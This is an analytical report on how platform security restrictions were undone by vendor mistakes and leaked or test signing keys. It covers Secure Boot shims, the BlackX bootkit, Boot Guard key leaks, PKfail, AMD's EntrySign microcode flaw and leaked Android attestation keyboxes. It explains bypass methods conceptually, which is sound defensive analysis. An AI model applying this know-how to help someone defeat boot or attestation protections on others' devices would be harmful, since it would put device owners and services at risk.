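On 22 July 2019, Apple released iOS 12.4 without a fix it had included in iOS 12.3 two months earlier. The fix was for a use-after-free bug in the core of the operating system that Ned Williamson of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, had found. Apple may have built iOS 12.4 from a copy of the code that predated the fix, but the company gave no public explanation.

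Jailbreakers already had an exploit for the bug on earlier versions, so little new work was needed. On 18 August a hacker known as Pwn20wnd released a jailbreak for iOS 12.4, the first public one in years for an up-to-date iPhone. Owners chose to run it on their own phones, but a criminal would have had to get a malicious app onto the victim's phone or combine the bug with another, such as one in the web browser.

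Apple restored the fix in iOS 12.4.1 on 26 August and thanked Pwn20wnd in its security notes. Exploiting the bug was a technical attack, but Apple's error made it possible again.

### The eleven shims

The makers of Linux, the free operating system, need their boot programs to run on PCs that trust Microsoft's signature. They release new versions too often to send each one to Microsoft, so they use a shim, a small boot program that Microsoft signs once. The shim contains the Linux maker's certificate and accepts whatever that maker signs, so one Microsoft signature can admit many other files. Some of the old shims that ESET examined accepted fewer than ten programs, and others accepted close to a hundred.

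ESET found 11 shims, all version 0.9 or older, that an attacker could use to bypass Secure Boot. Some had flaws themselves, and they also accepted old copies of GRUB 2, the program that usually loads Linux, with flaws that had been public for years. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dates some of the shims to 2013. ESET researcher Martin Smolár stressed that an attacker needed only an old shim and a basic understanding of how shims work, not a new vulnerability.

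CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), a notice from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists where the shims came from. Several belonged to Linux distributions, including Red Hat, Oracle and openSUSE. Others came with disk-wiping or PC-diagnostic software, and one was part of Abitti, a system from the board that runs Finland's school-leaving exams. A PC could be at risk without any of these products installed, because an attacker could bring one of the shims to any computer that trusted the Microsoft certificate for outside companies' software. The attacker also needed administrator rights or some other way to change what the computer started.

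Microsoft's mistake was leaving these files valid after others had found and fixed the flaws, not releasing them in the first place. Various companies had made their own versions of the shim and did not update them when the main project did, according to CERT/CC, and nobody put the old versions on the reject list. One flaw had been fixed and described in the project's public code almost exactly a decade before it received an official identification number. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) reports ESET's warning that a public catalogue of shim submissions goes back only to 2017, so nobody can say how many older shims PCs still trust.

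ESET reported the shims on 16 February 2026. Microsoft planned to block them in May but did so on 9 June, before ESET published its findings on 14 July. The certificate behind their signatures expired on 27 June, but a PC without the new reject list would still have accepted them. Nine days after the June update, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) described more signed boot programs that also had to be blocked. These programs endangered computers that trusted their vendors' certificates.

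### BlackX

ESET demonstrated what an attacker could do with the shims, and attackers have also used old signed boot files in practice. One example is BlackX, a bootkit, which is malicious software that takes control before the operating system starts. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) compares it to BlackLotus, a bootkit that criminals were advertising in 2022. Both exploit Baton Drop, a flaw in old Windows boot managers that Microsoft fixed in January 2022.

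Kaspersky found BlackX in attacks on diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan in early 2026. The company suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, according to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026). The attackers had already broken into the networks and gained administrator rights. They used BlackX to keep their access and interfere with security software.

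Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры воскресили опаснейший буткит BlackLotus. Новый BlackX научился обходить защиту Windows*, reports that the infected machines had all the necessary Windows updates, although investigators had at first assumed they did not. The updates had supplied a repaired boot manager, but the PCs still accepted the old, flawed versions. To block those versions, an administrator had to take extra steps to add the 2011 certificate they relied on to the reject list. Kaspersky's researchers thought the attackers had probably counted on few organisations doing so.

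Microsoft left the last step to administrators because automatic revocation could have stopped some computers from starting, particularly those with several operating systems or old recovery tools. The company planned to enforce revocation in stages, and had not finished when Kaspersky published its report in October 2026. The certificate's expiry on 19 October again made no difference.

BlackX is a technical attack, since it depends on a flaw in the boot manager's code. It is also good evidence that unrevoked files matter in practice, because the attackers defeated Secure Boot on machines whose administrators could reasonably have thought them protected. The evidence about scale is weaker, since Kaspersky described a few targets in one region. According to Antipov, Kaspersky's products cut the detected attack short by blocking an attempt to disable the antivirus software.

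### Partner firmware that undid Intel's limits

A chipmaker can also lose control of a restriction through the companies that build products around its chips. Companies that make motherboards, the main circuit boards of PCs, for Intel processors ship their own firmware, which has twice given buyers something Intel had meant to withhold.

The earlier case concerned the speed of Intel's desktop processors, which is the base clock multiplied by a number called the multiplier. Intel locks the multiplier on most of these chips and charges more for models marked with a K, which let owners raise it. Before the Skylake generation of 2015, owners gained little by raising the base clock instead, because this also sped up other parts of the computer, which soon failed. Skylake separated the clocks of those parts from the base clock. From December 2015, ASRock, Supermicro and other board makers offered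 firmware that let owners raise the base clock on locked chips. Owners only had to install it, but they lost some functions, including the processor's built-in graphics.

Intel responded within about two months by giving board makers new microcode that blocked the method, and ASRock removed the feature from later firmware. Intel said it did not recommend overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) on processors not designed for it. But owners who kept the older firmware could continue overclocking.

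The later case involved AVX-512, a set of instructions that speeds up some heavy calculations by handling 512 bits of data at a time. Intel's Alder Lake processors, launched in November 2021, combined large performance cores, which had the circuits for AVX-512, with small efficiency cores, which did not. Intel did not offer the instructions on these chips, but several motherboard makers provided a setting that enabled them if the owner turned off the efficiency cores.

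In early 2022 Intel began disabling the AVX-512 instructions through microcode included in new motherboard firmware. As with Skylake, this affected only people who installed the update. In March, Intel told Tom's Hardware that it had not used fuses to disable AVX-512 on some early desktop chips but planned to do so from then on. After that, firmware could no longer enable the instructions on new processors.

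Neither case was a leak, because nobody disclosed a secret. "Vendor error" fits only loosely, because the board makers acted deliberately. Intel's mistake, if it was one, was to leave in place a commercial limit that its partners could remove to sell more boards.

### The PlayReady files

In June 2024 a Microsoft engineer exposed information about PlayReady, Microsoft's system for controlling who can decrypt films from streaming services, but did not give anyone permission to run any software. The engineer posted details of a crash involving the Apple TV service on a public forum, with a 771-megabyte attachment. The attachment contained more than 260 internal files, according to *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* by Security Explorations, the research firm that reported the posting.

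The firm's inventory of the leak lists compiled code libraries with debugging information, settings for Warbird (Microsoft's tool for making programs hard to analyse) and a file of definitions that programmers use to build software. This is more limited than the leaked source code that accounts of the incident often refer to. The firm confirmed that these files were enough to build a working PlayReady component without Warbird's protection. It judged that someone could also use them to work out how PlayReady operates, including the version that relies on protected hardware.

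That would save an attacker time, but the files alone did not decrypt films or let another machine pose as a licensed player. The attacker would still have to find a flaw or obtain a device's secret keys and certificate, which other companies had lost in separate incidents. Security Explorations had announced successful attacks on PlayReady's software version before the files were posted, so those attacks did not depend on them. The firm was in a dispute with Microsoft over payment for that research, which is a reason for some caution about its assessment of the damage, but not about its list of the contents.

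Microsoft removed the post within 12 hours of the firm's warning on 12 June, but the attachment remained available for about two weeks. On 26 June the company said it did not consider the matter a vulnerability requiring a fix, because the post was already gone. However, it blocked access to ZIP archives that other employees had attached to forum posts.

### How long the exposures lasted

Vendors took from two weeks to about a decade to release a remedy after an exposure. The dates below are when a remedy became available, not when every device received it.

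| Case | Start of exposure | Remedy | Interval | Left open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot debug policy | By March 2016 | Updates in July and August 2016 | At least five months | Possibly some old boot managers |
| iOS 12.4 | 22 July 2019 | iOS 12.4.1, 26 August 2019 | Five weeks | Phones still on 12.4 |
| Eleven shims | About 2016, when the project fixed one of the flaws | Reject list, 9 June 2026 | About ten years | PCs without the new list |
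| Boot managers that BlackX used | January 2022, when Microsoft fixed the flaw | Revocation that administrators must activate | More than four and a half years by October 2026 | PCs without that revocation |
| Skylake overclocking | December 2015 | Microcode, February 2016 | About two months | Boards with older firmware |
| AVX-512 on Alder Lake | November 2021 | Microcode in early 2022, then fuses | A few months | Early chips with older firmware |
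| PlayReady files | 11 June 2024 | Removal of the file, about 26 June 2024 | Two weeks | Copies already downloaded |

Much of the difference comes from who controls the devices. Apple makes the iPhone and its software and approves each installation, so it could replace a bad release without worrying about other companies' products. On PCs, Microsoft's signature covers boot programs from many companies, and blocking one can disable a computer that still needs it. CERT/CC advises administrators to update a machine's trusted certificates and boot programs before applying the reject list, because otherwise the machine may block its own new software.

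The PlayReady files were exposed for two weeks, the shortest time of all, but Microsoft could not revoke them. People can read the files without a device having to accept them, so any copy made in that time stays useful for as long as PlayReady works the way the files describe.

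## Firmware signing keys that leaked or were never secret

Someone who obtains a vendor's private signing key can sign as many files as they like, rather than being limited to a file the vendor signed by mistake. The vendor cannot add these files to a reject list if it has never seen them. Several PC makers have had such keys leak since 2022. Other keys were never properly secret, because they were samples for testing or, in AMD's case, an example printed in a public standard.

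### How Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware

Secure Boot checks the programs that a PC's firmware loads, but it assumes that the firmware itself is genuine. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware before it runs. Intel supplies the checking program, while the PC's manufacturer supplies the firmware and signs it. The chapter *Intel® Boot Guard* in TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2019), a guide for firmware developers, gives the sequence:

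1. The processor checks Intel's signature on a small program called the authenticated code module, then runs it.
2. The module reads a key fingerprint that the manufacturer burned into fuses in the chipset, which connects the processor to the rest of the PC. It uses this fingerprint to check the key manifest, a short file that the manufacturer signed with the matching private key.
3. The key manifest contains the fingerprint of another of the manufacturer's keys. The module uses it to check the boot policy manifest, which the manufacturer signed with that other key.
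4. The boot policy manifest contains the fingerprint of the initial boot block, the first piece of the manufacturer's own firmware. If the fingerprint matches, the module starts the boot block.
5. The boot block checks the rest of the firmware. Intel's module leaves this to the manufacturer because checking everything would take too long.

The manufacturer has two keys so that it can recover if one leaks. *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), by the firmware security company Binarly, explains that a manufacturer can use one key manifest key for a series of products and a separate boot policy key for each model. If a boot policy key leaks, the manufacturer can issue a firmware update with a new boot policy key and a key manifest that approves it.

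There is no such remedy when the key manifest key leaks. Its fingerprint is in the fuses, so the machine will never accept a manifest signed with a different key. Even the manufacturer's later updates must rely on the leaked key to pass the check. Anyone else with the key can keep signing firmware for as long as the machine is in use. Binarly describes Boot Guard on such machines as compromised forever and advises people to treat it as disabled.

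Manufacturers did not always keep the two keys separate. Binarly found that Lenovo used the same key for both manifests on some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktops, so a leak of that key would have defeated both checks. Lenovo has used 72 different keys for key manifests since 2015, which limits how many products the leak of any one key can affect.

### Three leaks of Boot Guard keys

Binarly's researchers have found private Boot Guard keys in three collections of files that became public. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, give these counts:

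| Source of the keys | How they got out | Private Boot Guard keys | Known to affect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo-related source code, 2022 | Someone posted it on GitHub | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel | Leak; unclear whether deliberate |
| MSI, 2023 | Criminals stole and published company files | 4 | 116 MSI products | Leak (theft) |
| Clevo, 2025 | The company included them in a firmware update package | 2 | 15 firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops | Vendor error |

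The 2022 files totaled six gigabytes and contained firmware for PCs with Intel's Alder Lake processors, including code from Intel, Lenovo and the firmware company Insyde. The GitHub account's name suggested a link to LCFC, a company that makes computers for Lenovo, but Matrosov and Pagani say it is still unclear whether the posting was accidental or malicious.

In a statement reproduced in CNCF's *Intel's Alder Lake BIOS leaked*, Intel said a third party appeared to have leaked the code. The company did not think the leak exposed new vulnerabilities, because it did not rely on secrecy to protect its code. That argument is reasonable for source code but not for private keys, which have no protection except secrecy.

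Binarly at first wrongly thought that the keys were probably meant for test builds and would never appear in products on sale. It had searched Lenovo's public firmware in November 2022 and found no product that used them, and an Intel module in the leaked files was marked as a debug version. By July 2023, Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reported that devices from several companies relied on the keys. Binarly's count of the keys also fell from eight in 2022 to five in 2025, perhaps because some product lines shared a key.

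The MSI keys came from a ransomware attack. MSI confirmed in early April 2023 that hackers had broken in, and a group called Money Message demanded $4 million, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). The group said MSI had refused to pay, and it began to publish the stolen files. Besides the Boot Guard keys, the files contained 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affected 57 products.

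Reports disagree about whether the stolen Boot Guard keys affected 116 or 166 products, but 116 is the better-supported figure for MSI. The first accounts, in May 2023, gave Binarly's figure as 116 MSI products. Binarly's own article that July gave 166 without mentioning a revision, though its figure for the image-signing keys was still 57. In 2025, after searching a newer collection of firmware, Matrosov and Pagani again wrote 116. The higher number may have included other companies' devices, but it is more likely a typing error.

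Some coverage described the stolen material as Intel's private key. Intel replied that manufacturers generate Boot Guard keys themselves and that "these are not Intel signing keys" (quoted in ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). The design supports Intel's account, because Intel's own signature covers the module in step 1 and the leaked keys belong to steps 2 and 3. Nobody could use the leaked keys to sign a new Intel module or firmware for a PC whose fuses hold a different fingerprint.

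Clevo, which designs laptops that other brands sell under their own names, released private keys itself by including them in its update packages. In March 2025 the developer Thierry Laurion told Binarly that people on a firmware forum had noticed the keys. Binarly downloaded a package and found two keys inside a program, and also unencrypted in some of the other files. Customers need only the signed firmware to install an update, so Clevo had no reason to send out the private keys.

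Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists the 15 firmware images that used the keys. Twelve were for Gigabyte laptops, one was for an XPG laptop and two had no brand in their names. The newest dated from February 2025, a month before Laurion's report. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package, but by October it had announced no remedy for machines already sold, according to CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

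### How key reuse spread the damage

If every manufacturer had generated its own keys, each leak would have affected only one company's products. The Clevo keys ended up in Gigabyte and XPG products because those brands sold laptops that Clevo had designed. It is harder to explain why Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products all depended on keys from the Alder Lake files.

Binarly had not previously seen two manufacturers with the same Boot Guard key. In 2023 it suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers, which would contradict Intel's statement. Binarly's July 2024 report, *PKfail*, instead said that Intel had distributed the keys with its reference code (sample firmware that manufacturers adapt) and that companies had then used them in finished products. The later explanation seems more likely. It fits the debug marking that Binarly had noticed in 2022, and it is compatible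 with Intel's statement if manufacturers were supposed to replace the sample keys but some did not.

The MSI files also contained what Binarly calls an Intel OEM key (an OEM is the manufacturer of the finished device). Binarly considers it more powerful than a Boot Guard key because it can also authorise a debugging mode that lets someone control the manufacturer's firmware over USB while it runs. Binarly found the same key in source code from ASUS and on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. The key may have been left over from development. It spread to more companies than the MSI Boot Guard keys but to fewer products, with Matrosov and Pagani counting 14 affected devices.

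Matrosov and Pagani also measured the share of firmware released each year from 2020 to 2025 that used leaked Boot Guard keys. It peaked around 2023, but some firmware from 2025 still used the keys, even without counting Clevo's. They attribute this to the fuses. A company that stops using a leaked key in new models still needs it to update old ones, so a leaked key in new firmware does not necessarily mean that the company has ignored the leak.

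### What an attacker could do with a Boot Guard key

An attacker with a leaked key must also be able to write to the chip that stores a PC's firmware, so the key alone does not allow a remote takeover. CERT/CC says the attacker could do this with physical access to the machine or through privileged update software, and Binarly adds that they could exploit a flaw in the firmware's write protection. They could then install altered firmware that would pass Boot Guard's check and survive an operating system reinstall.

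Owners can use the keys too. Boot Guard protects a PC's owner from intruders but also prevents the owner from replacing the manufacturer's firmware. A ServeTheHome reader welcomed the MSI leak in the hope that people would be able to modify their own machines.

Security specialists disagreed about how dangerous the MSI leak was. In Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023), John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich said that stolen signing keys usually lead to incidents for years, especially when only a firmware update can replace them. Bud Broomhead of Viakoo, another security company, thought the threat was relatively low because an attacker would have to go through so many steps.

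The evidence so far supports Broomhead. Binarly checked all the firmware on MSI's website for suspicious differences from earlier releases and concluded that the hackers had not planted malicious code. That check would have missed altered firmware distributed elsewhere, but none of these accounts of the three leaks describes an attack that used the keys. Attackers who already have high privileges on a PC also have easier methods, such as exploiting old signed boot managers, as the bootkits BlackLotus and BlackX did.

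The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring, though, because most security software cannot inspect a PC's firmware, as CERT/CC pointed out in another notice, *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024). A careful attacker could therefore remain undetected for a long time, and affected machines will accept the leaked keys for as long as the machines work.

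### PKfail

PKfail is Binarly's name for a related failure in Secure Boot. A key exchange key authorises changes to the lists of programs that a PC accepts and rejects, and the Platform Key authorises changes to the key exchange keys. Anyone with the private half of the Platform Key can therefore approve their own key exchange key, add their own program to the accept list and run it with Secure Boot still on.

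Each manufacturer should generate its own Platform Key and keep the private half in secure hardware. But many start with firmware from a specialist company such as American Megatrends International (AMI), whose sample code included a test Platform Key. The key's certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expected manufacturers to replace the key before selling their products. Many didn't, and nothing stopped them automatically because the firmware doesn't check the label.

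AMI told CERT/CC that it provides test keys for development, not production. Its competitor Phoenix Technologies said that every independent firmware company had at some point had a partner who failed to replace test keys. AMI's private keys were not well kept secret even before one became public, because AMI had shared them with its commercial partners.

The public leak apparently came from an employee of a company that developed firmware for other brands. On 18 January 2023 someone opened a GitHub page with source code for PCs that used AMD processors, according to Binarly's slides for the LABScon security conference. The files included the private half of an AMI test key, encrypted with a four-character password that ordinary password-guessing software could find. The owner deleted the page in May, and AMI used a copyright complaint to remove the remaining copies on 6 June.

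The key was therefore public for about four and a half months. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, dates the leak to December 2022 instead. That may be when the programmer recorded the files, since GitHub preserves dates from before an upload. Almost nobody noticed the leak at the time. Binarly identified the key in 2024, after coming across the "DO NOT TRUST" label while adding Secure Boot checks to its software.

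### How common the test keys were

Binarly's software extracted the Platform Key from each of the 80,000 firmware images in the company's collection and looked for keys that were not meant for production. The images spanned more than ten years and covered every major manufacturer. About 10% of them had such a key, as did 8% of those from the previous four years. Binarly identified 22 different keys and listed almost 850 affected devices. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

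The key that leaked on GitHub was in 364 products from seven manufacturers, including gaming laptops and server motherboards. This group is smaller but more serious, because anyone could have copied the private key. To use any of the other 21 keys, an attacker would need another leak or a copy from somebody who had received the sample code.

The 10% is a share of firmware files, not of PCs in use, so a model's sales don't affect its weight, and a model with many updates counts many times. Binarly also had data from a free website, opened when it announced PKfail in July 2024, where people could upload firmware and have it checked.

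*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, September 2024) reported that 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8%, contained a test key. Pagani gives the share as 8.5%, apparently by dividing by the number of clean images instead of the total. By October 2025, 1,380 of 13,125 images were affected, or 10.5%, according to Matrosov and Pagani.

These results are close to those from Binarly's own collection, but the agreement is partly luck. Going by the two totals, 589 of the roughly 3,000 images uploaded after September 2024, or 19%, were affected. The later visitors probably included more people who already had reason to suspect their machines. The website is better evidence of where test keys turned up. Pagani lists ordinary computers, medical devices, cash machines, shop tills and voting machines.

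Sixty-one of the uploaded images contained a test key from another vendor, Insyde, which had generated it in 2011. Binarly had seen the key before, but only in machines from the early 2010s. Some of the images also contained certificates from 2023 and 2024, so manufacturers must still have been using the key more than a decade after Insyde made it.

An earlier warning came in 2016, when test keys in finished products received an official vulnerability number. The number of affected firmware images kept rising for a while, fell between 2017 and 2020, and then rose again until 2024. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, began searching firmware for the labels "DO NOT TRUST" and "DO NOT SHIP". Its check could not find keys stored in compressed form, so some affected firmware still got through.

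The 2024 announcement had a clearer effect. By the spring of 2025, Binarly had found no newly released firmware with a test key, and by that October it had found "almost no" cases. Publicity probably mattered more than new knowledge, since manufacturers could always have read the label on their own keys. But the drop is only in new releases, and older PCs keep the test key until somebody updates them.

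Owners can at least make that update, because the Platform Key is in rewritable storage, not fuses. Microsoft and its partners published a tool that replaces the test keys, and Supermicro said its latest firmware had fixed the problem. Intel said it no longer supported the products on Binarly's list.

To exploit PKfail, an attacker needs privileged access to the PC and the private half of its Platform Key. Binarly demonstrated the attack on a Gigabyte machine. Neither Binarly nor CERT/CC reported that criminals had used it, but firmware is hard to inspect, so attacks could have gone unnoticed.

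Binarly also found that Supermicro had signed a boot program with a key marked as a test key. The program runs on the separate small computer that lets administrators manage some Supermicro servers remotely. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key had not leaked and was as well protected as its production keys. Binarly agreed that the key had not leaked but doubted that it was as well protected. In 2025 the newest firmware still used the key. This is poor practice, but not an exposure unless the private key has left Supermicro's control. If it ever does, the problem may be harder to fix than PKfail, because Binarly suspects that the matching public key is in memory that can be written only once.

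### EntrySign and the example key

AMD's microcode check depended on a key that anyone could look up. Rizzo and colleagues at Google extracted the key for EntrySign from an old Zen 1 processor. It was an example that NIST, the US standards agency, had published to show programmers how to test their work. AMD had used it in every generation up to at least Zen 4.

The choice of key looks absurd, and one contributor to the security mailing list hosted by Openwall reacted with disbelief. Another suggested a plausible reason (Openwall, 2025). AMD probably did not realise that the key had to be secret, so a well-tested example would have seemed a sensible choice.

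AMD's more basic mistake was using the key with CMAC, a function that combines a message with a key to produce a short code. Google identifies this as the root cause in an explanation that Openwall also quotes. A signature scheme needs a fingerprint function for which nobody can make two different files with the same result. CMAC is meant for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. Anyone who knows the key can construct another message with the same code, which is how the researchers could forge their updates.

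A random key would not have prevented the attack, because every processor would still have needed a copy, and the researchers had extracted theirs before they recognised it as the published example. Matrosov and Pagani call the example key the root cause, which overstates its importance. Reusing the key across several generations made matters worse, because a key extracted from one old chip also worked on much newer ones. EntrySign is therefore best classed as a technical attack on a flawed design. Using a published key was a vendor error that made the attack easier, but the attack did not depend on it.

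A separate vendor error revealed the flaw while AMD and Google were still keeping it confidential. On 21 January 2025, Tavis Ormandy, another Google researcher, noticed that an ASUS support page for a gaming motherboard listed a fix for an "AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability". Ormandy (2025) complained in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* that this was the only public copy of the fix and that people were already discussing how to extract it. Linux users could not yet get the fix through their normal updates.

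ASUS took the page down. According to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, AMD and Google announced the flaw the following month, and Google published the details and its tools on 5 March. For about six weeks, a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw by studying the fix. There is no sign that anyone did so before the announcement, and ASUS had not exposed the key itself.

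AMD said that an attacker would need administrator rights on the computer and the ability to write malicious microcode. This is difficult, but an attacker who succeeded could control how the processor carries out its instructions. In one demonstration, the instruction that should produce random numbers always returned four. A program that relied on it to make encryption keys would produce predictable keys.

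An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36347*, lists no exploitation of AMD's microcode flaw. However, in *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, Kollenda described how researchers used it to load homemade microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and study how they work. AMD had issued patches for some processors, so the group kept its test machines unpatched. The restriction on loading microcode was therefore broken in practice, though the known users were examining their own hardware.

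### Android's platform certificates

On 11 November 2022 the Google researcher Łukasz Siewierski identified at least ten leaked Android platform certificates that criminals had used to sign malware. A phone maker uses its platform certificate to sign the core parts of Android on its devices. According to IT Brew's *Danger of leaked platform certificates raises questions about security for Android phones*, an app signed with the same certificate can run with the privileges of the whole system, including access to the user's data.

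IT Brew does not explain how the malware's makers got the matching private keys, which could have been stolen, sold or published by accident. A leak or a vendor error almost certainly exposed them, because private signing keys should never have been inside a phone, where an attacker could extract them.

The attackers needed much less access than in the PC cases. They only had to get someone to install an app, and didn't first need administrator rights or access to a firmware chip. This is probably why ordinary criminals used these keys. Erick Galinkin, an analyst at the security company Rapid7, said the samples were mostly adware (software that shows unwanted advertisements) and generic programs for stealing information, with none of the quiet, sophisticated spyware a government might use.

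The abuse affected the phones' owners and did not unlock the devices for them. A platform certificate gives an app more power inside Android, but the boot chain uses other keys to check which operating system a phone may start. Galinkin also warned that nobody could tell whether only those ten certificates had leaked. Siewierski's list came from certificates on known malware, so it would not include a stolen key that was still unused or had been used only against a few targets.

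## Device keys lost by manufacturers: phone attestation and video protection

An attestation key, unlike a signing key, has to be inside the phone, and a disc player also needs a secret key to decrypt films. When many companies make the devices, each handles these secrets, and a service that trusts the whole system accepts keys from any of them. One careless manufacturer can therefore undermine a check that all the others have implemented properly.

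### What an Android phone proves about itself

A bank's app can check whether anyone has tampered with an Android phone. The app has the phone create a new key in its secure hardware, either a protected part of the main processor or a separate chip. The phone then signs a statement about the new key with its attestation key. The statement records whether the bootloader is locked, whether the operating system passed the boot checks, how recent its security updates are and which app requested it.

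The phone sends this statement with a chain of certificates. The key in each certificate signs the next one, starting from a root certificate that Google publishes. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* advises companies to check the chain on their own servers, because a compromised phone could falsify a check run on the phone itself.

Owners who install a different operating system usually have to unlock the bootloader first. The phone still works, but its secure hardware reports the change, and some apps then won't run. The GrapheneOS project, which develops an alternative version of Android, asks app developers to accept its boot keys through the same attestation system and lists apps that reject GrapheneOS.

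Anyone with a copy of an attestation key can sign a false statement so that a modified phone passes for an untouched one. The copy does not unlock bootloaders, and because phones use this key only for signing, it does not reveal data stored on other phones.

### Keyboxes and how they escape

For years, Google supplied the attestation keys and manufacturers installed them in phones on the production line. According to Barnes and Willden's *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (2019), this became compulsory for phones with Android 8.0 or later. In *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), Google describes the arrangement as complicated and admits that it created a risk of factories mishandling the keys.

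Many phones share each key to protect privacy. If every phone had its own permanent key, apps could use it to recognise that phone. Android's compatibility rules, which Unplugged reproduces, therefore require manufacturers to share attestation keys across many devices. The rules suggest one key for a whole model, or one for every 100,000 units if the manufacturer makes more than that.

A keybox is the file that carries a key and its certificates into a phone. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for services that rely on attestation, explains that many manufacturers encrypt the file separately for each phone. Only the secure hardware in that phone can decrypt it, so a copy is useless anywhere else.

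Engineers also need to load keys into prototypes, so Android's sample code and suppliers' test tools often accept unencrypted keyboxes. If a manufacturer or supplier uses an unencrypted keybox in phones for sale, anyone who obtains the file can use the key. Google forbids this, but A-SIT Plus says automated tests cannot reliably detect it, so Google depends partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. PC makers had made a similar mistake when they shipped AMI's test keys in finished products.

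Keys have also leaked through firmware updates. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes manufacturers whose update packages contained a keybox and who also published the means to decrypt it. Guardsquare, which sells app protection, leaves open whether they did so knowingly. Clevo made a similar error by including private Boot Guard keys in its update packages.

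Other attestation keys come from technical attacks that exploit flaws in a phone's secure hardware. Guardsquare and A-SIT Plus both describe keys that manufacturers failed to protect, so GrapheneOS is too narrow in calling hardware exploits the only practical way to defeat attestation. It is usually impossible to tell from a keybox on a forum whether someone extracted the key from a phone or the manufacturer failed to protect it. Google's public reason for revoking a key may be no more specific than "key compromise".

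### Revocation and honest owners

Google publishes a list of attestation keys that services should no longer trust. Barnes and Willden introduced it in 2019 to replace an older revocation system they had found too inflexible. An entry can be permanent or temporary and can give a reason, such as a software flaw. Phones with a revoked key can still sign statements, so the list protects only services that check it.

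Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. It says it usually revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak.

Revocation also affects unmodified phones, because every phone with the revoked key fails the check. According to XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, owners could lose access to protected video or Google Pay, and only the manufacturer could repair the phone.

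Google can avoid some of this harm by waiting until the affected phones have received new keys, if their design allows it. It also says the scale of the impact influences how quickly it acts. This is understandable, but the most widely shared keys may stay valid longest after a leak as a result, even though they are as useful to an impostor as any other.

People who modify phones trade working keyboxes. A-SIT Plus passes on community reports that Google commonly revokes a traded key within "days to a couple of weeks" once many people use it. Some sellers advertise "VIP" keyboxes that supposedly last for months or years. Many offers are effectively scams, because Google has already revoked the key or soon will. A-SIT Plus treats all of this as anecdotal, and the reports contain little about keys that only a few people use.

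Those keys may last longer. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) says the company detects maliciously used keyboxes two months earlier on average. Licel sells that detection service, so it has a reason to emphasise the delay. But its figure does not necessarily contradict the community reports, since a key that circulates privately is harder for Google to find. Guardsquare has also seen people keep a copied key on one device that answers attestation requests for other phones, so the key never appears online.

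Sources also disagree about who benefits from leaked keys. A-SIT Plus thinks they mainly help owners who have modified their own phones, because criminals running large campaigns would need a constant supply of unrevoked keys, and phishing is cheaper. Licel says criminals already use leaked keyboxes to pass online identity checks, but it gives no count of cases. Both could be right, since a fraudster who uses a few phones to open accounts needs far fewer keys than someone trying to infect thousands of strangers' phones.

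### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's replacement for factory keys is Remote Key Provisioning (RKP). Bires (2022) wrote in *Upgrading Android Attestation* that Google wanted to remove secrets from the factory and to have a way to restore trust in phones after a compromise.

Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware, as in the scheme Shen and colleagues designed. The factory reads out only the public key and uploads it to Google.

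Once the phone is online, it generates a supply of attestation keys and sends Google a request to certify them, signed with its permanent private key. Google's server checks the signature against the public key from the factory and sends back certificates, which the phone stores until an app requests an attestation. Each app gets a different attestation key. When the certificates expire or the supply runs low, the phone requests more, and Google can refuse if it knows that the phone's software is compromised.

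The short lifetimes and separate keys protect privacy without making 100,000 phones share a key. Bires also says that the server that identifies the phone does not see the attestation keys, so Google cannot link the keys to a particular phone.

| | Factory keys | Remote Key Provisioning |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the private attestation key | Google supplies it to the manufacturer | The phone generates it |
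| Phones sharing the key | A whole model, or batches of about 100,000 | None |
| Lifetime | Indefinite, unless Google revokes it | Up to two months in 2022; 14 days by August 2026 |
| Phones affected by a revocation | Every phone with that key | As few as one |
| Root certificate since 10 April 2026 | Old | New |

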